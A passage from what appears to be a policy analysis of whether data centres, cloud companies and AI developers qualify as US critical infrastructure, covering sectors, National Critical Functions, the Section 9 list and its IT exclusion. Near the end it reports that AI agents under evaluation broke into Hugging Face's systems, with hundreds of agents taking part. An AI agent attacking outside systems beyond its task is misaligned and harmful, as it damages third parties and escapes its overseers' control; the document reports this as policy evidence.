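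A large cloud data centre usually holds both kinds of equipment, with processors and disks alongside the routers and fibre that connect them to the outside world. Montgomery wrote that data centres and cloud infrastructure "fall in part under both sectors", which seems right. Biden's definition of a sector in NSM-22 covers assets and networks as well as organisations, so one building can contain parts of two sectors.

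A cloud failure can also disrupt companies in other sectors. In October 2025 a fault in the domain name service of a single AWS region (a group of data centres that serve one area) disrupted the payment app Venmo, Delta Air Lines, and two of the largest American communications companies, AT&T and Spectrum. Montgomery cited an estimate that the outage, which lasted less than a day, may have cost the global economy billions of dollars. Ten years earlier, DHS had written that the Communications Sector had "few significant dependencies" on other sectors, which is hard to reconcile with the disruption at AT&T and Spectrum.

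### Cloud companies

Cloud companies rent out processors, storage and software over the internet. Of all compute providers, they most clearly belong to an existing sector, because the Information Technology Sector's council named cloud service providers in its 2023 charter and AWS had a seat on the council.

The whole of a cloud company could also arguably be placed in the Communications Sector, but none of that sector's five segments covers rented computing. In the 2015 plan, DHS listed cloud computing among the areas in which the sector had advanced. It also described the internet as made up of suppliers, networks and service providers, "all of whom are part of the Communications Sector". Read literally, that would include AWS and much of the technology industry. DHS can't have meant that, because in the next sentence it treats hardware, software and operating systems as outside the sector.

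A cloud company's computing business probably belongs to the Information Technology sector, while its long-distance network probably belongs at least partly to Communications. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run private networks between their data centres, which fit the description "private enterprise data" networks quite well.

Lawmakers have considered going further and singling out the largest cloud companies. PubKGroup's *Critical Infrastructure Designation for Major Cloud Service Providers*, a short news summary, describes a debate from before Congress passed CIRCIA, the incident-reporting law, in 2022. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to recommend cyber policy, proposed that operators of critical infrastructure report cyber incidents in return for some liability protection and access to government resources. Lawmakers discussed whether "systemically important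 critical infrastructure" should include AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. That category would have selected particular companies or systems for their importance, whereas a sector includes both large and small companies.

Biden's 2024 memorandum disappointed some experts by not making cloud computing its own sector, according to CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*. Critical infrastructure policy could still cover cloud companies, since they could remain in the Information Technology Sector.

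### Operators that lease space

Companies such as Equinix and Digital Realty lease space in data centres to customers who install their own computers. These companies supply the building, electricity, cooling and guards, but not necessarily any hardware or software, so they fit the 2016 plan's function of providing IT products and services less well than cloud companies do. A company that leased out only an empty shell would look like a commercial landlord and might fit better in the Commercial Facilities Sector, which includes office buildings.

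Many data center operators also connect their tenants' networks to each other, and some run internet exchange points. Those services fit the Information Technology Sector's function of internet routing and connection, the Communications Sector, or both. The 2016 plan also counts operations among IT services, and keeping a customer's servers powered, cooled and connected is arguably part of operating them.

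CISA's pandemic guidance on essential workers, issued in March 2020 and revised into 2021, supports placing these operators in Information Technology. The guidance put communications and information technology under one heading but gave each its own list. The information technology list included data-centre operators, along with their heating and cooling engineers, electrical engineers and security staff, the kinds of workers employed by a company that leases out data-centre space. It also included workers supporting cloud computing services.

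The guidance shows how CISA sorted these jobs when it had to, but it is limited evidence. CISA had reason to be generous about who could go to work during a pandemic, and it was classifying workers rather than companies. It also didn't distinguish an operator that leases space from a bank that runs its own data centre.

CISA seems to have continued to approach data-centre operators through the information technology sector. Scott Algeier, who runs the sector's information sharing centre, IT-ISAC, told the House subcommittee in his written statement that its members include data centres, cloud providers and AI companies. CISA had wanted to meet IT-ISAC's data-centre group to learn how data centres and other infrastructure depend on each other. The meetings hadn't happened, because the government shutdown had put the CISA team on furlough.

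### Developers that own their data centres

A developer that trains and runs its models in its own data centre may not rent any of it to others. xAI's site in Memphis, for example, was built for xAI's own models. The 2016 plan covers every stage of producing an IT product, from research to maintenance, so a data centre that a developer uses to make and deliver its product belongs to the sector along with the developer.

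How the owner uses a data centre therefore matters more than what the building contains. If a bank used a data centre full of the same processors to detect fraud, it would more naturally belong to the Financial Services Sector. Likewise, if the narrow reading of the Information Technology Sector were right and a company that only sold a chatbot fell outside it, the main argument for including that company's data centre in the sector would also fail.

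Google avoids that risk because its cloud business would keep its data centres in the sector. Any developer's private fibre links between sites might also belong to the Communications Sector. ARI's proposed AI sector would instead include the communications links between AI data centres.

### The April 2026 hearing

On 29 April 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee held a hearing on data centres, telecommunications networks and space systems. Its stated purpose was to examine whether DHS had the authority, resources and structure to defend them (House Homeland Security Committee, *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Announces Hearing on Combating Cyber Threats to Telecom Networks*, 2026).

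The subcommittee's chairman, Andy Ogles, complained that the current framework "does not provide a clear, unified approach to data center security". He said it wasn't clear which agency should understand the risks, coordinate with industry or lead the response to an attack. This is partly overstated, because DHS, through CISA, leads both the Information Technology and Communications sectors, so a data centre that falls under both still has one lead agency. But the Department of Energy leads on electricity and the Environmental Protection Agency on water, and data centres need large amounts of both.

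The witnesses differed on what to do:

- **Montgomery** suggested a sector combining data centres and cloud providers, because the same companies often own both.
- **Robert Mayer** of USTelecom, a trade association for broadband companies, saw a benefit in data centres having "a unique coordinating council".
- **Samuel Visner**, chair of the space industry's information sharing centre, called it "absolutely necessary" to find a way to treat data centres as critical infrastructure.
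- **Algeier** took no position on a separate sector, but said that data centres were "integrated already into the critical infrastructure discussions".

CyberScoop and a summary from Nimitz Tech (2026), a newsletter on congressional hearings, both present the first three as supporters of a separate designation. Mayer's support may have been narrower, because a council gives companies a place to meet, and data centres might have one without a sector of their own. Visner's words could also apply to better protection within the existing sectors.

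Montgomery went further in answering questions than in his written statement, where he recommended a separate sector for space systems but not for data centres. He instead asked Congress to make CISA explain where data centres and cloud infrastructure fit in the existing sectors. That request is probably the best evidence in the hearing record of how unclear the present arrangement is, because Montgomery, an experienced specialist in infrastructure policy, had concluded that data centres were in two sectors but still thought Congress needed CISA's explanation.

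Algeier's reassurance was weaker than it sounded, because many of the discussions that may have included data centres had stopped. By his own account, the sector councils had not met their lead agencies for more than a year, because DHS had abolished the advisory system under which they met. A task force that brought the information technology and communications councils together to work on supply chains had also expired in January 2026. ANCHOR-CI has since given CISA a new way to bring the two industries together.

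Supporters of a separate sector also cited the industry's concentration. Montgomery wrote that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 63 percent of the data-centre market, and press reports repeated the figure. His source was a guide to cloud service providers worldwide, so the figure is better understood as a share of the cloud market. It leaves out much of the leasing business and the data centres that companies run for themselves.

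The hearing did not designate data centres as critical infrastructure. MeriTalk's *Data Centers, Satellites Could Gain Critical Infrastructure Label* reported afterwards that Congress was considering a designation, and one security vendor quoted by ClearanceJobs went further, describing a "move by Congress to designate" them. In June, American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) was still calling for AI data centres to become the seventeenth sector.

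The same report describes AI data centres as falling under various sectors with different lead agencies. That would be true of data centres run by banks or defence contractors, but less so of the large cloud sites that most concerned the subcommittee. The American Security Project makes a better case about dependencies, pointing out that no federal body is responsible for where water systems and information technology meet. A data centre that clearly belongs to a sector can still shut down if a small municipal utility stops supplying its cooling water.

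### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck three AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The American Security Project calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI. Montgomery counted only two sites, perhaps leaving out the one in Bahrain that CyberScoop included. According to Montgomery, one strike did little to disrupt services, but another cut off millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi from transport, food delivery and financial services. Iran said it wanted to identify the sites' role in supporting its enemy's military and intelligence work.

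The strikes are strong evidence that a government at war may regard American-owned data centres as targets, but much weaker evidence that the sites were critical infrastructure under US law. All three were outside the United States. That alone doesn't exclude them, because the statute covers assets vital to the United States without specifying where they must be. DHS has had a programme for such cases, the Critical Foreign Dependencies Initiative, which its 2016 plan lists among the Information Technology Sector's international efforts. But the reported harm fell mainly on people in the Gulf, and Montgomery wrote that the strikes failed to degrade American military capabilities.

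They don't show that sites in the United States face the same danger either. Montgomery thought Russia and China were more likely to attack the US homeland with cyber operations than with missiles. The American Security Project found that no legal framework defines what the US government owes to privately owned data centres abroad that are linked to the United States.

### Whether classification passes to the customer

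A developer does not join its cloud provider's sector by renting computing power, because sectors group companies by what they do, and the developer uses computing power rather than supplying it. In the 2015 plan, DHS treats other sectors as customers of the Communications Sector that are responsible for keeping their own operations going through "redundancy and diversity of service". A hospital that buys telephone service stays in the healthcare sector, and the same reasoning applies to a developer that buys cloud services.

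If anything, a supplier might take on its customers' classification. Under NSM-22, a sector includes organisations that "provide or enable" a common function. A cloud company that hosts many banks' systems arguably enables financial services, so it might belong to the banks' sector as well as its own. But a customer doesn't usually enable its supplier's function, so this wording gives little reason to place a developer that rents computing power in its supplier's sector.

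The statutory definition applies to each asset separately, but the reason a data centre is vital can affect whether an AI developer using it also has a claim to qualify. If the data centre were vital because it processed card payments for half the country, a developer with servers in the next hall would not qualify on that basis. The developer's service would have a strong claim, however, if the data centre were vital because hospitals across the country depended on the developer's AI model running there, since losing the service would cause the harm. The service would keep that claim if the developer moved to another building, because it would qualify independently of the data centre.

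The type of lease also matters. A developer that rents processors from AWS owns none of the machines, but one that leases an empty hall from Equinix and installs its own servers owns and operates equipment that might be critical.

### A model in a cloud company's data centre

Suppose Anthropic runs Claude on rented processors in an AWS data centre in Virginia, and keeps a copy of the model's weights and training code there. Under a typical arrangement, ownership and sector would look like this:

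| What is there | Who owns it | Closest sector |
|---|---|---|
| Building, power and cooling | Amazon or its landlord | Information Technology, as part of the cloud service |
| Processors and disks | Amazon | Information Technology |
| Fibre links to other sites | Amazon or a telecoms company | Communications |
| Copy of the weights | Anthropic | Information Technology, through Anthropic's business |
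| Training code | Anthropic | Information Technology, through Anthropic's business |
| Service that answers requests | Anthropic | Information Technology |
| Data that customers send | Usually the customers | Depends on the customer |

The sectors in the table don't determine whether the weights, the training code or the service is critical infrastructure. Each would need a separate argument.

The case for counting the weights as critical infrastructure would be weak as long as Anthropic kept copies elsewhere, because destroying one copy would not disable the model. Losing the training code would harm the country even less. If every copy of the code disappeared, Claude would still answer requests, and the main harm would be to Anthropic's work on later models.

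The case for calling the service critical is the strongest of the three. The service could survive the loss of the building only if Anthropic could find enough processors elsewhere, and the American Security Project reports that demand for AI computing exceeds supply. With no spare capacity, a fire in Virginia could cut off many of Claude's users even if every file survived. The processors would then be harder to replace than the model, so the case for calling Amazon's part of the arrangement critical is stronger than the case for the weights.

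Amazon also sells access to Claude through its own platform, Bedrock. A hospital that uses Claude through Bedrock sends its requests to a service that Amazon operates, though Anthropic still owns the model. If that service became vital to the country's hospitals, Amazon would operate the critical system as well as own the machines.

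## Do AI services perform a National Critical Function?

AI services probably perform at least one National Critical Function, because CISA's list of 55 functions includes providing information technology products and services. They also help other organisations perform functions such as medical care and payments. If a widely used model failed, most of the harm would probably come from disruption to those other functions. Neither role by itself gives a company a legal duty or benefit. The list may also change, because in 2025 President Trump told the Department of Homeland Security to propose changes to it.

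### Why CISA looked beyond sectors

CISA (2019) published the National Critical Functions in April 2019, after working with all sixteen sectors and with state and local governments. Its director, Christopher Krebs, described them as a move away from an "individual, sector-specific lens". Sectors are a poor guide to failures that spread from one sector to another. A burst water main can close a hospital, but water and healthcare are separate sectors with different lead agencies.

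CISA first identified functions that must keep working, such as supplying water, and then looked for the companies, equipment and technologies that support them. A single function may need companies from several sectors. *Status Update on the National Critical Functions* (Kolasky, 2021) gives electric facilities, banks and communications hubs as examples of organisations that produce functions together.

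The test in CISA's *National Critical Functions Set* is whether a function's "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would do debilitating harm to the country. CISA sorted the 55 functions into four groups:

| Group | Number of functions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Connect | 9 | Internet routing, satellite access, internet-based content |
| Distribute | 9 | Transmitting electricity, carrying cargo by rail |
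| Manage | 24 | Medical care, payments, elections |
| Supply | 13 | Water, IT products and services, research and development |

CISA's analysts then divided the functions further, and by December 2021 they had identified 3,319 sub-functions. Kolasky wrote that they would next identify the systems, assets and components that support them. AI may appear in that work, but CISA doesn't seem to have published all of it.

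### Performing a function and supporting one

A company performs a function if it provides the thing named in the function. It supports a function if someone else uses its product to provide that thing, which makes the product a dependency of the function. A power station performs the function of generating electricity and supports medical care. CISA's analysts made a similar distinction between the parts that "produce or deliver" a function and the function's dependencies, though "performing" and "supporting" aren't official categories.

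| Function | Example of AI use | Who performs the function | Role of the AI service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provide IT products and services | A software company pays for access to a model | The AI developer | Performs |
| Provide internet-based content, information and communication services | Someone asks a chatbot a question | The AI developer | Performs |
| Provide medical care | A doctor reads a model's summary of a patient's records | The hospital | Supports |
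| Provide payment, clearing and settlement services | A bank uses a model to review suspicious transfers | Banks and payment networks | Supports |
| Perform cyber incident management | A security team uses a model to sort alerts | The security team | Supports |

The first two functions closely match two of the six that the Information Technology Sector's councils had agreed on a decade earlier. All of the six except domain name resolution reappear on CISA's list with little change. The reasons for placing OpenAI in that sector are therefore also reasons to think its services perform these functions. However, CISA later defined each of the 55 functions, and those definitions could be narrower than the titles.

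In some cases, it is harder to tell whether a developer performs a function or only supports it. A developer's own laboratory arguably performs "Research and Development", while a model that helps a drug company's chemists only supports it. A school that uses a chatbot in lessons still does the teaching, but if someone learns algebra entirely from a chatbot, the AI service performs something close to "Educate and Train". A developer that sells to the Pentagon might also perform "Provide Material and Operational Support to Defense".

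A company can perform a National Critical Function without being important. The maker of a photo-editing app also provides an IT product, but the country would still have IT products if that company closed.

Supporting a National Critical Function can matter more than performing one. Kolasky's list of weaknesses that could cause national harm includes "dependence on a common technology" and "provision by few entities". He noted that organisations use certain operating systems to deliver most of the functions. Organisations could come to depend on a frontier model in a similar way if hospitals, banks and government agencies all built their work around it. In August 2026 Kolasky told CyberScoop that every sector "is going to rely on" AI, which suggests he thought this dependence was still growing.

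It is hard to tell from a technology alone whether it is a critical dependency. CISA's *Executive Order 13873 Response* (2020), an assessment of technology supply chain risks, lists among its difficulties that the same hardware or software can support critical functions in some systems and unimportant ones in others. This is especially true of general-purpose AI models. The same model, running on the same machines, might summarise a patient's medical history and then write a birthday poem. The developer may not know how much of the model's traffic comes from hospitals, particularly if they use it through another company's software.

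### Models that keep running but give wrong answers

Suppose that after an update, a hospital's model starts leaving drug allergies out of its summaries of patients' records. The service still answers every request, so it would be a stretch to call this "incapacity or destruction", as the statutory definition requires. A lawyer could argue that a system is incapacitated if it can't do its job safely, but CISA's wording fits much more easily. If doctors relied on the summaries and prescribed dangerous drugs, "dysfunction" would describe the effect on medical care. If an attacker had tampered with the model to cause the same errors, "corruption" would fit too.

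Those words apply to the function, not to the model. A model could make thousands of mistakes a day without corrupting medical care if doctors caught them by checking the original records. The danger would grow if doctors came to trust the model and checked less often.

Wrong answers could also do harm for longer than an outage. A hospital would notice within minutes that a model had stopped responding, but it might take weeks to notice the missing allergies, and until then it would have no reason to switch to another model. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop with industry and government, lists identifying false information as one of the difficulties of managing generative AI.

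Kolasky also counted the loss of public confidence in a function as a harm, even if the function works properly. News of the allergy fault might lead patients to distrust hospitals whose models had made no such mistakes.

### An illustration: a model fails for three days

Suppose 1,000 American hospitals use the same model to write up appointments and summarise records, and the model stops working from Monday morning until Thursday. The figures in this example are illustrative.

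The function "Maintain Access to Medical Records" would hardly degrade, because the hospitals would still have the records. "Provide Medical Care" would slow down. If each hospital treated 500 patients a day, and staff spent an extra five minutes on each patient's paperwork, the outage would add 125,000 hours of work over three days. At $100 an hour, the extra work would cost $12.5 million.

Kolasky suggested, as examples, that CISA could set a threshold for power cuts at $500 million of business interruption, or at 100,000 customers without electricity for more than 48 hours. CISA doesn't appear to have set a threshold for AI, but the extra paperwork would cost only one-fortieth of Kolasky's $500 million figure.

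The total would be much higher if the hospitals had to cancel treatment. At about $167,000 per hospital per day, losses would reach $500 million in three days. Delayed operations could also lead to deaths, which CISA counts separately from economic harm. The harm therefore depends mainly on whether the hospitals could keep treating patients without the model.

The same is true of banks. If a bank used the model only to answer customers' questions, its customers would wait longer for help, and consumer banking would degrade slightly. But if the bank's software held every suspicious transfer until the model had reviewed it, transfers would pile up and the payments function would degrade too. The bank could release them without review, but it would risk more fraud. Systems that use older kinds of machine learning would keep working. Crichton and colleagues noted that infrastructure operators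 had long used such systems to find patterns in data and make forecasts.

A hospital that already had a contract with a second AI developer and software that worked with either model might switch models within hours. Without those, it would have to negotiate terms for handling patient data, adapt its software and test the new model's answers, which could take weeks. If the model was built into another company's product, the hospital would have to wait for that company to switch. The second developer would also need enough spare computing power for a sudden rush of customers. These times are guesses, since there appears to be no public measurement of how quickly hospitals or banks can change models.

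Many users might therefore be unable to switch within three days and would have to work without a model. TechTarget's *CISA launches critical infrastructure cyber resilience initiative* reports that CISA has urged infrastructure operators, including healthcare organisations, to plan to run without outside suppliers and to practise changing to manual work. CISA had cyberattacks and geopolitical conflict in mind, but the same preparation would help in an ordinary outage. A hospital that had followed this advice would lose time but could probably keep treating patients.

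**What evidence would be needed.** To call the effect debilitating, an investigator would need to know:

- which hospitals and banks used the model, including through other companies' products, and for what
- how much treatment they cancelled and how many payments they delayed, compared with a normal week
- whether more patients died or came to harm than usual
- how soon users switched to another model or went back to manual work
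- whether the harm spread to functions that didn't use the model

It would be hard to find out how many hospitals or banks depend on a given AI model, because there seems to be no public count. In 2024, Crichton and colleagues wrote that it was unknown how many organisations in finance, energy and water were using AI, or for what purposes.

The harm wouldn't have to reach every state. Kolasky wrote that the country's tolerance for risks to the functions is "often far below nation-wide impacts". An outage that mainly delayed paperwork probably wouldn't be debilitating, but one that closed operating theatres across a region might be.

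### What GAO found in 2022

CISA had trouble interesting other organisations in the functions. For GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), auditors interviewed people from the energy, water, critical manufacturing and information technology sectors, as well as officials from six states and six of CISA's ten regions. Most of the federal and nonfederal stakeholders said they were generally uninvolved with the functions, were unaware of them, or didn't understand their goals. They also didn't understand how the functions affected planning or where their own organisations fit into them. Only seven of the 25 infrastructure owners and operators interviewed both knew of the list of functions and supported it, according to SC Media's *DHS, CISA must better coordinate with stakeholders to protect critical infrastructure*.

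HSToday's *Stakeholders Say CISA’s Critical Infrastructure Prioritization Program Does Not Reflect the Cyber Threat* reports that CISA responded that it planned to build the functions into its wider work on priorities. The agency also said it had already used them to analyse the effects of COVID-19 and of the 2021 cyberattack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel company. This doesn't conflict with what GAO heard, because CISA's analysts could find the functions useful even if few companies had heard of them. But it suggests that an AI developer would struggle to work out its place among the functions without CISA's help.

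### Whether the functions are still in use

CISA probably still had the National Critical Functions in December 2026, though it seemed to rely on them less than before. Trump's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) listed them among six sets of "overlapping and overbroad 'functions'" and set a deadline of 18 March 2026 for proposing changes. The order didn't abolish the functions, and the Department of Homeland Security doesn't appear to have published a proposal or announced their repeal.

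In November 2025, eight months after the order, CISA's website still described the National Critical Functions as "a vital framework for cross-cutting risk analysis" and included a promise of further work on them. This is weak evidence because agencies often leave old pages online.

The National Critical Functions had started to lose prominence before Trump's order. In July 2021 Biden made it his administration's policy to focus on the systems that support them, but he left them out of NSM-22 three years later. CISA has changed its language too. In its *Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2025, CISA took responsibility for helping to reduce the most significant cyber risks to the functions. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical infrastructure* (2026), a summary of the October 2026 strategy, refers only to "essential functions" and doesn't name the list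 of 55.

The new strategy also commits CISA to helping the White House develop a National Risk Register, according to MeriTalk. CISA had been building its own risk register around the functions, and it isn't clear whether the White House will use that work or start again.

The thinking behind the National Critical Functions has lasted better than the list itself. Jamison (2026) reports in *CISA, Army Partner to Strengthen Defense Critical Infrastructure Cyber Resilience* that CISA and the Army are moving from designating whole companies or other entities toward protecting particular defence capabilities.

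### What follows legally from a match

Performing or supporting a National Critical Function doesn't appear to change a company's legal position. CISA presents the functions as a way to analyse risk. It doesn't attach duties or benefits to them or name the companies that perform them. Performing or supporting a function also doesn't show that a company owns critical infrastructure under the statutory definition, because losing one company's products might not debilitate the country, even though losing all IT products and services would.

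Matt Hayden, the former homeland security official, seemed to give the functions a larger role when he told CyberScoop in August 2026 that being designated as critical infrastructure means being "identified as being a component of a national critical function". This reasonably describes why the government might single out a company, but it isn't a legal test.

A match could still matter indirectly, by influencing which companies the government studies or puts on its lists. In its 2020 supply-chain assessment, CISA used seven communications functions to decide which technologies to examine first. RAND's *Identifying and Prioritizing Systemically Important Entities* (2023) proposed identifying systemically important entities by their potential to affect the functions, then ranking them by size and by how closely they are connected to others. The research covered companies that write software,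 so the method could plausibly pick out an AI developer whose models support many functions. CISA commissioned the research but may not have adopted the method.

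## Could an AI developer be on the list of infrastructure at greatest risk?

A frontier AI developer could be on the Section 9 list, the government's list of infrastructure where a cyber incident could be catastrophic. President Obama kept some information technology off the list, but the exclusion probably covers a developer's products and consumer services, not the data centres and systems behind them. It would be harder to show that an incident at a developer could cause a catastrophe. The list is confidential, so outsiders can't confirm whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is on it.

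### What section 9 requires

In section 9 of Executive Order 13636, the White House gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 150 days to draw up the list. Critical infrastructure belongs on it if a "cybersecurity incident" there "could reasonably result in catastrophic regional or national effects". Those effects can be on national security, on economic security, or on public health or safety. The order uses the statutory definition of critical infrastructure, so the loss of anything on the list would also have to debilitate the country.

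Different harms can satisfy the two tests. A dam might pass the first because a city relies on its electricity, and the second because a hacker could open its gates and flood the valley below. This matters for AI because losing access to a model would cause a different kind of harm than a thief could cause with a stolen one.

Obama didn't define "cybersecurity incident" or "catastrophic". The words "could reasonably result" suggest that a catastrophe must be plausible but needn't be likely, and "regional" means that harm to one part of the country can be enough.

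The best guide to "catastrophic" may be the U.S. Senate's *Cybersecurity Act of 2012* (2012), a bill that never became law. Its sponsors would have covered infrastructure only if damage or unauthorised access could reasonably lead to one of three results:

- an interruption of life-sustaining services that caused mass casualties or mass evacuations
- catastrophic economic damage, such as the failure of a financial market
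- a severe loss of national security capabilities

The bill doesn't bind anyone interpreting the order, but Obama issued the order to address much the same problem after Congress had failed to pass such a law.

The Secretary must use consistent, objective criteria and consult widely, including with sector councils, owners and operators, regulators, universities and outside experts. Obama also listed the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, and ANCHOR-CI could presumably take its place. The Secretary could consult a developer without a council seat as an owner or outside expert. Section 9 also provides for other interested parties to submit information, so a hospital association could tell the department that its members depend on a particular model.

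The Secretary reviews the list every year and then sends it to the president. Yearly reviews are useful for AI because a model that few hospitals use one year might be in most of them two years later.

Owners of listed infrastructure get a confidential notice with reasons, and can ask the Department of Homeland Security to reconsider. The Secretary of Homeland Security sent the president the first list on 19 July 2013, according to Inside Privacy's *DHS Announces Reconsideration Process for Critical Infrastructure at Greatest Risk*. The department's *Notice of Completion of Notification of Cyber-Dependent Infrastructure* announced in April 2014 that the notifications were complete, so an owner that had heard nothing by then was presumably not on the first list.

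A company might also be able to ask to be listed. Chemical Facility Security News' *Volunteer for CDCI Status* (2014), a blog post on the department's notice, interprets the reconsideration process as open to facilities that want the designation. If the department accepts that interpretation, an AI developer could apply without waiting for officials to choose it. No other classification of critical infrastructure has a similar option.

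The department doesn't appear to publish a count of listed entities. In 2013 Defense Daily reported that Kolasky, then leading the department's work on the order, had called the list "relatively small". This list is separate from the classified list of assets that Congress required in 2007. The Congressional Research Service reports that only 88 of the 1,404 assets on the classified list were in the higher of its two levels.

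### How the exclusion got into the order

Obama barred the Secretary from identifying "any commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services" under section 9, but he did not define either phrase. The exclusion came from bills that Congress considered in 2012, and the White House added it to the order late that year.

The earlier of two Senate bills set out its limits on designation in more detail. According to *Senate Omnibus Cybersecurity Bill Emphasizes Critical Infrastructure Protection, Information-Sharing*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, the government couldn't have designated commercial hardware or software, or services that supported them, but it could have designated assets or systems that used those products. The later bill, from July, would have barred the government from identifying any "commercial item that organizes or communicates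 information electronically", and its list of limits didn't repeat that systems using such items could be designated.

The White House (2012) sent agencies a draft of the order on 28 September 2012 that contained no exclusion. Under that draft, the Secretary would have listed infrastructure where an incident could have a "debilitating impact", drawing on the classified list of assets from 2007. The draft of 21 November excluded commercial products but didn't mention consumer services. Rosenzweig (2012), a former homeland security official, published that later draft after it leaked.

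Technology companies may have asked for the change. In late December, Carlton Fields' *The White House is Finalizing an Executive Order on Cybersecurity* (2012) reported that the White House had added several provisions as a direct result of meetings with private-sector leaders. The law firm didn't link the exclusion to those meetings, but a software company would have had a clear reason to want one.

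Before Obama signed the order in February 2013, the White House narrowed the list by adding consumer services to the exclusion and raising the test from "debilitating" to "catastrophic". The second change is a good reason to read "catastrophic" as a stricter test than "debilitating".

People were unsure what the exclusion meant even then. Techdirt's *Here We Go Again* (2012) called it an "oddity" and asked readers to explain it, while suggesting that it might reassure technology companies that feared being listed. The exclusion's text is narrower than the label "IT Carve-out" in Mintz's *Summary of Executive Order on Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2013), which makes it sound as if Obama had exempted the whole industry.

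### What the exclusion protects

On a narrow reading, the exclusion protects only the product or service itself. Even if hospitals rely on Microsoft Windows, the Secretary couldn't list Windows, but could list a hospital network that used it or a data centre that Microsoft owned. Similarly, the Secretary couldn't list the consumer version of ChatGPT, but could list the data centre where it runs or the place where OpenAI stores the model's weights.

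A broader reading would exempt most of what a developer sells and the systems needed to provide it. The best argument for this reading is that, if the Secretary can't list a chat service, listing the servers used only to run it would have almost the same effect as listing the service itself.

The narrow reading fits the order better. Obama used the statute's phrase "systems and assets" for what the Secretary can list, and different words, "products" and "services", for what the Secretary can't. The earlier Senate bill made the same distinction expressly. Both bills also stopped the government from dictating how companies design particular information technology products. This suggests the senators were worried about officials interfering with product design, which is less of a concern when the Secretary lists a data centre.

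The July bill gives the broad reading some support, since an AI model, like almost any software, organises or communicates information electronically. But even that wording applied to an "item", which is a strange word for a data centre.

Obama's exclusion covers commercial *products* and consumer *services*, but not services sold to businesses. When a hospital pays to send requests to a model on a developer's computers, it is buying a business service. On a literal reading, the Secretary could list that service, though not the consumer chatbot that runs on the same model. The industry does call hosted software a product, so a developer could argue that the exclusion covers it. But companies were already buying plenty of hosted software in 2013, and the White House could easily have excluded "commercial information technology products and services" if it had wanted to.

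No official interpretation of the exclusion appears to be public. The Congressional Research Service repeated the exclusion in its review of the order without explaining it. The courts are unlikely to settle the question, because Obama wrote that the order creates no right that a party can enforce against the government. The department's lawyers therefore probably decide what the exclusion means, and a developer that disagreed would have to make its case in a confidential request for reconsideration.

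### Three cases

The table applies section 9 to three things that could go wrong at a frontier developer. The last column uses the narrow reading of the exclusion.

| Case | Is it a cybersecurity incident at the developer's infrastructure? | Could the effect be catastrophic? | Does the exclusion apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights | Yes | Possibly, depending on what the thief does with the model | Not to the system that stores private weights |
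| A widely used model stops working for weeks | Yes, if a cyberattack causes it | Only if essential services can't run without the model | Yes for a consumer chat service, probably not for a service sold to businesses |
| A developer's own agents attack another company | Unclear | Possibly, depending on what they attack | Not to the system that runs the agents |

### Theft of model weights

If a foreign intelligence service broke into a developer's network and copied the weights of its best model, that would be a cybersecurity incident in any ordinary sense. The July 2012 bill would have counted the theft of data essential to running covered infrastructure as a significant cyber incident, even though the owner would still have the data.

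The theft wouldn't immediately harm the developer's customers, because the original model would keep running. It could lead to a catastrophe later, for example if the thief used the model to attack banks or power companies. Whether a catastrophe "could reasonably result" would depend on how much the stolen model added to what the thief could already do. If anyone could download a model that was nearly as good, it would add little. The developer might lose billions of dollars, but that alone wouldn't be a catastrophe for a region or the country.

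The first test is a bigger obstacle. The weights alone would probably fail it, because copying them doesn't incapacitate or destroy them, and a developer with spare copies could survive losing one.

The department could get around this by listing the larger system that stores the weights and answers customers' requests. If hospitals and banks couldn't work without that system, it would pass the first test, and the danger of theft could satisfy the second. But if another developer had no important customers, the department couldn't list its systems, even if the theft of its model would be just as dangerous. That seems an odd result for a list of infrastructure at greatest risk, but it follows from Obama's use of the statutory definition.

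The exclusion probably wouldn't prevent a listing. A developer that keeps its weights private sells access to the model, not the weights, so a store of weights isn't a commercial product. On the broad reading, the developer could reply that the weights are the most important part of the product. It would have a better case if it sold customers copies of the weights to run on their own computers, because then the weights would be a product in the ordinary sense.

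### A long outage

An attacker could disable a model by deleting the weights and every backup, or by locking the developer out of its own computers. Either would clearly be a cybersecurity incident at the developer. A fire or a faulty update by the developer's own engineers probably wouldn't be, even if customers lost the service for just as long. But the Secretary has to consider what a cybersecurity incident *could* do, so an accidental outage would still be useful evidence of how much harm a deliberate one might cause.

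The harder condition to meet is that an outage could be catastrophic. If hospitals used the model only for paperwork, as in the earlier example of a three-day failure, an outage would delay their work and cost them money but cause nothing close to the mass casualties in the Senate bill. An outage could be catastrophic if emergency departments across a region couldn't treat patients without the model, or if payments stopped because banks had no other way to check them. Hospitals and banks usually plan for the loss of their computer systems, so this much dependence on one model seems unlikely today. It could arise without the developer noticing, though, if many other companies built the model into their own products.

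The department would also have to decide what to list. A consumer chat service would fall under the exclusion even if millions of people used it for medical advice. The business service that hospitals used would probably fall outside the exclusion on the narrow reading. If both services ran on the same servers, the department could list the servers based on the hospitals' use alone.

### Agents that attack outside systems

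In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out multi-step tasks with little human help. OpenAI published its account the next month in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated separately and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack.

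The July attack was a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face. Section 9 concerns incidents at the infrastructure the Secretary is considering listing, so the attack is better evidence for listing Hugging Face than for listing OpenAI. If many companies download models and software from one site, an intruder who tampered with those files could harm all of them. But nothing reported about the attack resembles a regional or national catastrophe.

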